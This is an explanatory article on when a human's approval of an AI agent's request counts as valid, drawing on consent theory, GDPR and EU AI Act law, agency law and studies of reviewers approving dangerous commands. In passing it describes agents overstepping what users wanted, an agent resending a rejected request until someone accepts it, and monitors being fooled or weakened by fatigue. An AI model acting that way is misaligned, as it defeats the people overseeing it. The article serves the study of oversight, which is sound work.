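# When a human overseer's approval of an AI request counts as valid

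## What does it mean for an approval to be valid?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. There is no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes agents as commonly planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Because an agent's actions have effects outside the conversation, many agents stop before certain steps and send a person a message asking for permission, called an approval request. The person who answers is the overseer, who may be a private user, an employee or an appointed reviewer. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and relies on the answer.

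An approval is valid if the overseer gave it under conditions that let it authorise the action. Only a valid approval can be proof of human oversight, though deployers often treat the overseer's click as proof.

### How an approval request works

The model writes its proposed action as a structured command, such as an instruction to remove a named file that already specifies whether the file goes to the trash or is permanently deleted. The software around the model holds the command, shows the overseer a message about it, and releases it if the overseer approves. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on authorisation in systems of several agents, describes this approval gate as the commit point, after which nobody can simply abort the action and fixing a failure takes compensating work. Software at the gate can check whether an action follows the rules, but it can only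 estimate whether the user wanted it, because that intention is in the user's head. Asking the user seems to be the obvious remedy.

Developers have other reasons too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists user confirmations as a defence against the agent's own mistakes, such as buying the wrong product, and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that no test before release can cover everything a flexible agent might do, so some checking has to happen while it runs. They also note that the user and the overseer are usually one person, who is trying to get a job done while supervising it. They add that having an overseer present does not make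 the oversight reliable.

How often the agent stops for approval is a design choice. IMDA's scale runs from a human reviewing every action to the agent working without approvals, where someone may audit it afterwards. In between, IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps such as payments, for unusual behaviour, and for anything above a limit the user has set. The overseer might only accept or reject a request, or might edit the agent's plan. For high-risk actions, the overseer might have to write a justification first.

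Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting problem as approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise requests less as they answer more of them. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on several of its plans, partly because users were approving 97 per cent of the prompts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If other developers follow, overseers will see fewer requests, and more will depend on each one.

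### Schulman's leash

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a much more demanding kind of approval. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), he worried that economic pressure will put AI systems in charge of companies, and perhaps of militaries and governments, even if those systems do basically what people intend. He suggested a "leash" that would require a sufficiently capable system to ask a human before taking any consequential action, such as making a transaction above some value or firing an employee. The human would have to understand the action's rationale, benefits and drawbacks rather than just press "Okay", and the AI might have to teach the necessary background and even set a quiz.

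Schulman called the idea deeply flawed in its own ways. It slows things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop it. He thought a more serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing work they should be able to do, and he compared this to a union keeping conductors on New York's subway trains. He also thought developers could start on it at once, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password is already useful against phishing.

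Another weakness of the leash is that the model enforces it on itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on when they act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All ten stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging somebody else's proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. But three of the models followed explicit written rules with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. Similarly, OpenAI found in its own tests that its agent asked before every financial transaction and before 91 per cent of the relevant actions, a figure the company considers an underestimate. A self-enforced leash therefore seems workable where someone has written down which actions count as consequential, which Schulman acknowledged still had to be done.

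His proposal also contains a partial theory of validity, since it makes the approval depend on what the overseer understands. It leaves other questions about validity open. For example, the system that seeks the approval would also teach the overseer and mark the quiz, and the proposal does not address this possible conflict of interest.

### Four questions about one click

Suppose a company uses an agent to reconcile its supplier accounts, which means matching invoices against payments and sorting out the differences. The agent sends the finance manager a request to approve a supplier's new bank details and a £48,000 payment to that supplier. One button approves both, and she clicks it.

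People tend to confuse four questions about an overseer's approval, though the answers can differ: whether she really approved, whether her approval was valid, whether it was wise, and who is responsible for the result.

A recorded click does not prove that the overseer approved. A phone in a pocket can register a tap, a colleague can use an unlocked laptop, and a manager who types "fine" may be answering the previous message. Philosophers disagree about what giving consent consists of. One view holds that it is a state of mind. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) explains that, on this view, communication only informs the other party that a permission already exists. The rival view holds that a person consents through some outward act. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a paper on consent for AI systems, Singh (2022) sees problems with both: a private decision does not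 explain how somebody else acquires a power, and a purely communicative account has difficulty with slips of communication. Singh borrows the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is acting without the consent one needs, and culpability, which is acting without believing one has it. A deployer that pays out on a stray tap may therefore have lacked permission and still be blameless, if it believed it had permission.

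Whether an approval is valid does not depend on whether it was a good decision. Suppose a woman lets an agent buy a non-refundable flight after reading the date, the price and the terms, and the next morning her client moves the meeting. Her approval was valid, even though it was a mistake. Now suppose an intern who is logged in as his manager approves an agent's request to delete a database backup without reading the request. The backup turns out to be a duplicate that nobody needed, but the approval was still invalid because no one with the power to authorise the deletion did so.

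Outcomes are easy to see, but they are a poor basis for judging whether an approval was valid. A deployer that relied on them would come to trust the intern and doubt the traveller. This approach is also objectionable in principle, because if a person's permission counted only when the decision was a good one, whoever judged the decision afterwards would hold the real power to permit.

Who answers for the result depends partly on what an approval does, and the literature on consent has the most to offer on that.

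### What an approval changes

Valid consent changes what other people may do. *Consent and Normativity* gives the nearly universal view that an impermissible act by B becomes permissible once A validly consents to it. Singh's example is the difference between borrowing and stealing. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) remarked on how strange it is that a nod can remove a long-standing barrier to someone else's action.

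The standard examples of consent concern a person's own body, property or privacy, but the £48,000 does not belong to the finance manager. Her click lifts a company rule, perhaps one that forbids any agent to pay a new account without a manager's approval. Consent can lift such a rule too. *The Scope of Consent* holds that consent can change ad hoc norms that people introduce by agreement, as well as moral, social and legal norms. But unlike a patient or a property owner, the manager must have authority from the company before she can give this consent.

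In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that "informed consent" has two different meanings in medicine. In one sense, it is an autonomous authorisation, which means that a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. Agreement alone is not enough. A patient may go along with a doctor's plan without giving permission for it, as a child submits to punishment from a school principal. A person who authorises something gives someone else their authority to act, takes responsibility for what follows, and understands that they are doing so. By this standard, an overseer who clicks Approve just to dismiss a dialog box has not authorised the AI's request.

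Validity also affects who is responsible for the result. Faden and Beauchamp hold that after an authorisation the two parties share responsibility, or the authoriser bears all of it, provided that the other party, in their case a doctor or researcher, carries out the act without negligence. Nobody can sue or discipline an AI agent, so any responsibility that does not fall on the overseer has to fall on the people and companies behind the agent. IMDA likewise insists that humans remain accountable, and tells organisations to allocate responsibilities clearly among the teams and suppliers involved. Someone is therefore responsible for a loss even if the approval was invalid, and a valid approval does not excuse a deployer that set the agent up carelessly.

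In its other meaning, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp call this effective consent and show that either kind of consent can occur without the other. Carol, aged nineteen, decides after long thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective. The reverse could happen under a North Carolina statute, where a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not. A patient who had been told nothing could also count as consenting if a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

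An approval log records effective consent in this sense. It can show the right name, time and button press even if the manager understood nothing about the request. Faden and Beauchamp say it is misleading to call effective consent "valid", as people sometimes do. The same caution applies to approvals, because a manager can satisfy the software's rule without authorising the payment.

They do not conclude that rules are worthless. Institutions need something they can monitor, and the cost and delay of a rule are legitimate considerations. What they offer is a way of comparing rules. Other things being equal, one set of requirements is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer real ones, and lets through fewer that only look real. Anyone who defends a rule that departs from the standard carries the burden of proof. A deployer could apply that comparison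 to two designs of an approval screen almost unchanged. (Faden and Beauchamp themselves keep the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, on historical grounds, though they grant that a broader concept could cover withdrawing money from a bank account or hiring an agent.)

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges their standard that consent to clinical research is valid only as an autonomous authorisation, and proposes judging validity by whether the parties dealt fairly with each other. This is a useful correction for approval requests because it takes into account the conduct of whoever asks. An account that considers only the overseer's state of mind could miss that the question was designed to get a yes.

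### From criteria to conditions

Singh's list of criteria covers both sides. He sorts them into three kinds of validity, a scheme he adapts from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The right-hand column below applies each criterion to approval requests.

| Kind of validity | Criterion | For an overseer answering an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | Others can observe the answer, and can tell which request it answers |
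| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the overseer |
| Subjective | Capacity | The overseer is mentally fit to decide |
| Subjective | Cognition | The overseer believes and intends what the click expresses |
| Subjective | Attention | The overseer is thinking about the request |
| Subjective | Truth | The overseer's relevant beliefs are true and complete |
| Practical | Statutes | The overseer meets the formal rules, such as age or rank |
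| Practical | Power | The asking side does not dominate the overseer |
| Practical | Honesty | The asking side does not mislead the overseer |

Singh wrote the list partly in opposition to computing's existing model of consent, "notice and choice", in which a company discloses its terms and the user clicks to accept. People accept whatever the terms are, because the terms are complicated and can't be negotiated. An AI request with a line of description and an Approve button is structured in much the same way.

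Two of the criteria are too strict as they stand. If every relevant belief had to be true and complete, any approval that rested on a factual error would be invalid, so hardly any mistaken approvals would count as valid. Singh also requires full attention, which few people still give after dozens of requests in a day. Faden and Beauchamp's threshold of substantial understanding is vaguer, but a deployer could meet it.

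There seems to be no settled standard for approvals of AI requests, and designers have not converged on one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. In the philosophy of consent, the encyclopedia entry *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) asks in what respects a person who consents must be informed, free and competent. An earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, also titled *Consent* (Simmons, 1998), rules out consent obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage, and adds that agreeing to a crime does not bind. Together with the extra step that the company's money required, these entries suggest five conditions for a valid approval: standing to permit the action, capacity to make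 the decision, knowledge of what it involves, freedom from improper influence, and a fair request.

Each of them depends on something that the finance manager's click doesn't show. She may be authorised to release payments but not to change a supplier's bank details. She may judge such requests well in the morning but much less well after a day of answering them. She may not know where the new details came from, and the request may not contain what she would need to find out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this problem in agent approvals generally. The agent may have given her reasons she could check, or it may have pressed her with a deadline that did not exist. With only one button, she could not accept the new account but hold back the £48,000 until someone had rung the supplier.

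## Who may give the approval?

Suppose the company in the earlier example lets its finance manager release payments of up to £50,000, but only the procurement team may change a supplier's bank details, because swapping account numbers is a common way to steal from companies. Then when the manager clicked to approve the request, she had the authority to release the £48,000 but not to change the account it went to.

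Authority over the matter is one part of standing. The overseer also needs the competence that the role demands, and a real power to refuse. (Whether she is in a fit state to decide on a given afternoon is a separate question, closer to what doctors assess as a patient's capacity.)

How much competence an approver needs depends on who bears the risk. A private user who lets an agent spend her own money needs no expertise, because people are free to make unwise purchases. But suppose a company appoints its marketing director to approve an agent's changes to the customer database, and she can't read the commands. If the agent deletes the company's own sales figures, the company can hardly complain that she lacked permission to approve the change, because it chose her. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, her approval gave no protection to those customers, who had no say in her appointment.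 Most of the law described below exists to protect people in their position.

### Token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a statute allows or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company can also avoid the article by having a human take part in the decision, which gives it a reason to appoint someone who will confirm whatever the software proposes.

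Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber cases, that European regulators' guidance requires more than symbolic human involvement. The reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, so a person who may only confirm it doesn't count. The regulators also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data.

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so it would not normally apply to a payment to a supplier. It is still the most useful law for this subject, because courts applying it have had to examine whether a particular human review was real.

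The EU Court of Justice first interpreted the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The Court had to decide whether credit scoring can itself be an automated decision (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

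The Court considered what determined the outcome in practice rather than who formally made the decision. Something other than the overseer could likewise determine whether an agent's requests are approved. If a risk score appears beside each request and the overseer approves everything marked green, the scoring software determines most of the decisions. But a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show this, because an overseer who carefully checks a good system will also agree with it most of the time.

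### The Uber drivers

The most detailed court discussion of a human reviewer is in an Amsterdam case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider facts beyond what the software provided.

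According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the first court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. On paper, this process is better than most approval requests.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court). BDK Advokati explain that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the result, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. Those three won, but the fourth lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human intervention plausible.

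The interview is an imperfect test, because an employee can hold one after making the decision, or can review a file thoroughly without speaking to anyone. It seems to have mattered because it was evidence of what a human did in that driver's case, whereas the protocols showed only what employees were supposed to do. A deployer with an approval log has a similar problem. The log proves that a request went to the right person, and a policy document may state that she examines each one, but neither shows that she could have changed the outcome or ever tried to.

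Uber then had to explain its automated decisions to the drivers. In October 2023 the district court found that it had failed to do so for two drivers, and that penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied further information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

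In August 2026, after a separate investigation, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over decisions taken between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had automatically suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently closed some when ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October.

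The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision adds little on how much is enough. The 2023 judgment remains the better guide, though a Dutch foundation's lawsuit against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries may add to it. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber also sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention.

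In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a consultant's commentary on the fine, Hennis (2026) argues that a company can't hand this duty to its software supplier, because Article 22 binds whoever decides about the person. That seems right, and it matters for companies that buy their agents from a vendor. Hennis also proposes that reviewers depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove they can. This is weaker as a test, because a reviewer whose system rarely errs has few reasons to refuse.

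### Britain's looser rule

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

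The Act wrote the idea of meaningful involvement into the statute but reduced the number of decisions that require it. British companies may now take most significant decisions without a human, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The change may lead to fewer sham reviewers, because a company that would have hired someone to click through a queue can now admit that the decision is automated and offer a human to those who object. Whether this protects people better depends on how many of them object, and on whether the person who responds has more power to change the decision than the sham reviewer would have had.

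### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on both the makers and the users of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

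- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act comes closest to an approval rule in Article 14(5), which covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. In most cases, the deployer may not act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

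None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the start for those uses to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

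Even then, many approval requests will fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. An agent that reconciles invoices is probably not high-risk, while one that screens job applicants probably is. For the systems those rules do cover, McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the overseer is. This is a little unfair, since Article 26(2) states the qualifications and leaves the appointment to the deployer. But McClune has a point about who gets appointed. She writes that some companies laid off senior staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may well have the competence, but their authority is more doubtful, because a contractor who keeps stopping the new system can easily be let go again.

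### What an effective overseer needs

The Act lists abilities but doesn't define effective oversight. Sterz and her co-authors try to define it by deriving four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk.

**Causal power** means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. **Epistemic access** means that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk. **Self-control** means that she can choose any available action and carry it through, which someone severely short of sleep may be unable to do. **Fitting intentions** means that she wants to do the job properly. The first three are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. So a deployer can't fairly blame an overseer for failing to stop something she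 had no power to stop.

In their account of causal power, Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still real. By this standard, a Reject button is a pseudo-option if the agent rewords the request and resends it until somebody accepts. A manager still has a real option if rejecting means an awkward call to a supplier.

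The harder cases lie in between. According to the paper, an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it if she thinks she would have no good explanation to give. She can still override it, but only by doing extra work that approving does not require. Singapore's guidance for agents suggests that overseers might have to justify high-risk approvals in writing, and requiring the same effort for either decision would remove the difference. Short deadlines can also weaken oversight, since an overseer who has only a moment to stop an action may have no power over it at all.

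According to the paper, the AI Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, since it regulates what people do and largely leaves out their motives. The paper's main concern here is conflicting roles. A personnel manager may have to pick the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them, and these duties can conflict. Conflicting roles are also common with AI agents, because the user who wants the task finished is usually also the overseer. For example, a finance manager whose bonus depends on closing the accounts by Friday has a reason to approve an agent's request on Thursday night.

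In the paper's account, competence is not one of the four conditions, but it makes them more likely to be met, and an overseer probably could not be effective without it. The paper also treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and does not specify how much is enough, which leaves the deployer or, eventually, a court to set the threshold.

The four conditions leave a more serious gap in an account of validity. The intern who approved the deletion of a backup while logged in as his manager could have met all four if he had read the request carefully and meant well, because the login gave him the power to stop the deletion. But he still had no right to permit it. Sterz and her co-authors are explaining what reduces risk, and a well-meaning intruder may reduce risk. An account of valid approval has to add that the overseer received this power from somebody entitled to give it.

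### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this. It presents the results of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The framework builds on the four conditions but defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation must designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Someone who merely happens to be at the keyboard is not an overseer. The framework also explicitly includes authority in the capability to intervene, meaning whether the organisation has granted the person the necessary access or permissions.

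The framework also divides oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop single outputs. In the systemic layer, they watch for patterns over time and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who finds a risk she can't deal with can pass it to another layer. Few approval screens offer this option. If the finance manager could send the new bank details to procurement, she would not have to choose between approving something outside her authority and blocking a payment that may be legitimate.

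Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Uber's requirement that two employees agree had the same potential weakness. A second approver helps only if both people know what each is supposed to check.

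Four worked examples show that people can fill in the template and learn from it, but not that overseers in organisations that use it catch more errors. The paper lists the evaluation of oversight as an open problem.

### "The manager said yes"

So far the overseer has answered the agent directly, but in a system of several agents, another agent may relay the answer. Suppose the agent that reconciles the accounts asks a scheduling agent to get the manager's approval, and the scheduling agent replies that the manager said yes.

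Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. It says that if an approval comes through another AI agent that lacks the authority to give it, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which is weaker than an approval. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information it has, especially when the action would be harmful or irreversible. The constitution also says that authority to approve can't expand as agents delegate work down a chain. The versions of the Model Spec that OpenAI published in 2025, before it reorganised the document in October 2026, had a more general rule with a similar result. Instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs had no authority by default, though a user or developer could delegate some to them.

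The law of agency, which covers people who act for someone else (the principal), has long dealt with such messages. It distinguishes two kinds of authority. **Actual authority** is what the principal has granted, either in words or by giving someone a job that normally includes the power. **Apparent authority** exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority. It can bind a principal who never granted the power.

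Two English cases show how this applies to relayed approval. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a shipping company's manager claimed that he had special approval for a three-year charter. The other side knew that he could not normally agree to one, but believed him. The House of Lords held that the company was not bound, because the belief rested on the manager's own word. In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), a customer knew that the bank's senior manager in Manchester could not approve a loan facility himself. The manager still sent a letter offering one, and the Court of Appeal held the bank to the offer. By giving him that position, the bank had led the customer to believe that he could pass on its head office's approval.

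Someone can therefore have the power to announce an approval without the power to give one, but the power to announce it must come from the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so these cases apply to it only by analogy. Still, they separate two questions that the message "the manager said yes" combines. Did the manager, acting within her powers, actually approve? If not, did the company do something that entitled others to believe she had?

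If the company had made the scheduling agent its official channel for approvals, a supplier who relied on the agent's message might be able to hold the company to it. The company could then owe the supplier money because of an approval that nobody gave. The reconciling agent can't rely on apparent authority, which exists to protect outsiders, because it is the company's own tool. It needs actual authority, so the sensible response to a relayed approval is to look for the manager's own answer in the approval system, or to ask her.

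Overseers can also break the chain of authority. A person who holds delegated authority normally can't pass it on without permission, so a manager who lets her AI assistant answer requests while she is on holiday has probably given no valid approvals in that time. McClune recounts a report of a similar case, in which OpenAI dismissed several of the contractors it pays to grade its models' answers for having AI do the grading.

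Agency law also allows ratification. A principal who learns the material facts can later adopt an act that somebody did in her name without authority, and the law then treats it broadly as if she had authorised it from the start. The procurement team could ratify the use of the new bank details if they turned out to be genuine, but if they were false, the company would be trying to recover £48,000 from a stranger.

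## How often do reviewers catch a bad request?

A finance manager with full authority over payments can still approve a fraudulent one if she doesn't look at it closely. Researchers can measure how often overseers do this by showing them requests they ought to refuse and counting how many they approve. A large experiment of this kind comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result because it offers an automated alternative to human approval.

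### One dangerous command per session

For a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

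The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining 110 commands got past both. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the check allowed, and behaved in the same way, they would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

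Testers also did worse as their sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Tiredness is the most obvious explanation, though some of the decline may come from differences between testers. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late in a session may have been mostly people who click through prompts quickly.

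The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code or data of their own at risk. A developer protecting her own database would probably check more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have helped them catch bad requests. Even if developers at work refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

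The automated check makes mistakes too. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the commands. In March, Anthropic had tried an earlier version on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to it. (Whether such a check should replace the human is a separate question.)

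### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. But the same population of users rejects 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they can be quite demanding.

One possible reason for the difference is that most commands deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automated reviewer at OpenAI. It considers only actions that would take Codex, the company's programming agent, outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can work freely. It approves about 99 per cent of them. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. If bad requests are that rare, a perfectly attentive human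 would also approve nearly everything, so the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of whether users are paying attention.

Rejecting a plan may also be a milder response than refusing a command. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a copy of Claude Code's documentation, users can answer a plan with "Keep planning", which sends their comments back to the agent for another round. If Anthropic counts that answer as a rejection, the 39 per cent includes ordinary requests for revisions.

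A user also sees a plan before the work starts, when she has just described what she wants and can easily check the plan against it. Commands come up during the work, often in a form that takes some effort to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a short setup script that could contain anything.

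Developers may also feel that they have already made the decision by the time a command arrives. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers supervise agents by setting limits in advance and working out the plan with the agent, as well as by watching it work and reviewing the result. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same research as showing that developers treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. A developer who works out the plan carefully but then approves the commands with little scrutiny is relying on the agent to follow that plan.

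Counting refusals also misses some supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder, covering the same study, calls the increase in interruptions small. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against one another, so the gap between 3 and 39 per cent can't show how much of the approving is careless.

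Many users have stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. About 43 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let almost any command run without a prompt. In the study of harmed files, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without approval.

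### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. At a severity of 7 out of 10 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions under the automated check. A gap appeared at every severity level tested.

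Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Because Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes by hand, the manual group may have had more production systems to damage. The safety systems may also flag sessions in which the check has just blocked something, which would add harmless sessions to the automated group and lower its percentage. And since users in manual mode can write rules that skip the prompt, some of the harmful commands may never have reached a human. The comparison fits with the experiment, but it can't show that a user who switched modes would more than halve her risk.

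### Checking without catching

Some reviewers look carefully and still miss the problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build small functions with a programming agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

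Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, though in 65 they made at least one check that the study did not require. Many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Overall, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, and they misread it in 5 of those.

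Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer would therefore learn very little from asking overseers to tick a box saying "I have checked this carefully". Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, while most approval prompts get a few seconds.

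After seeing their results from the first half, participants raised their success rate from 28 to 51 per cent, although practice may explain part of this. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

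Medical training did not solve the problem either. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November, reports a randomised trial with 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students. They were asked to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice to be right 90 per cent of the time in the first ten recordings, 60 per cent in the next ten, 50 per cent in the ten after that, and never in the last ten. As a further clue, the sound and the picture in the last ten came from different recordings.

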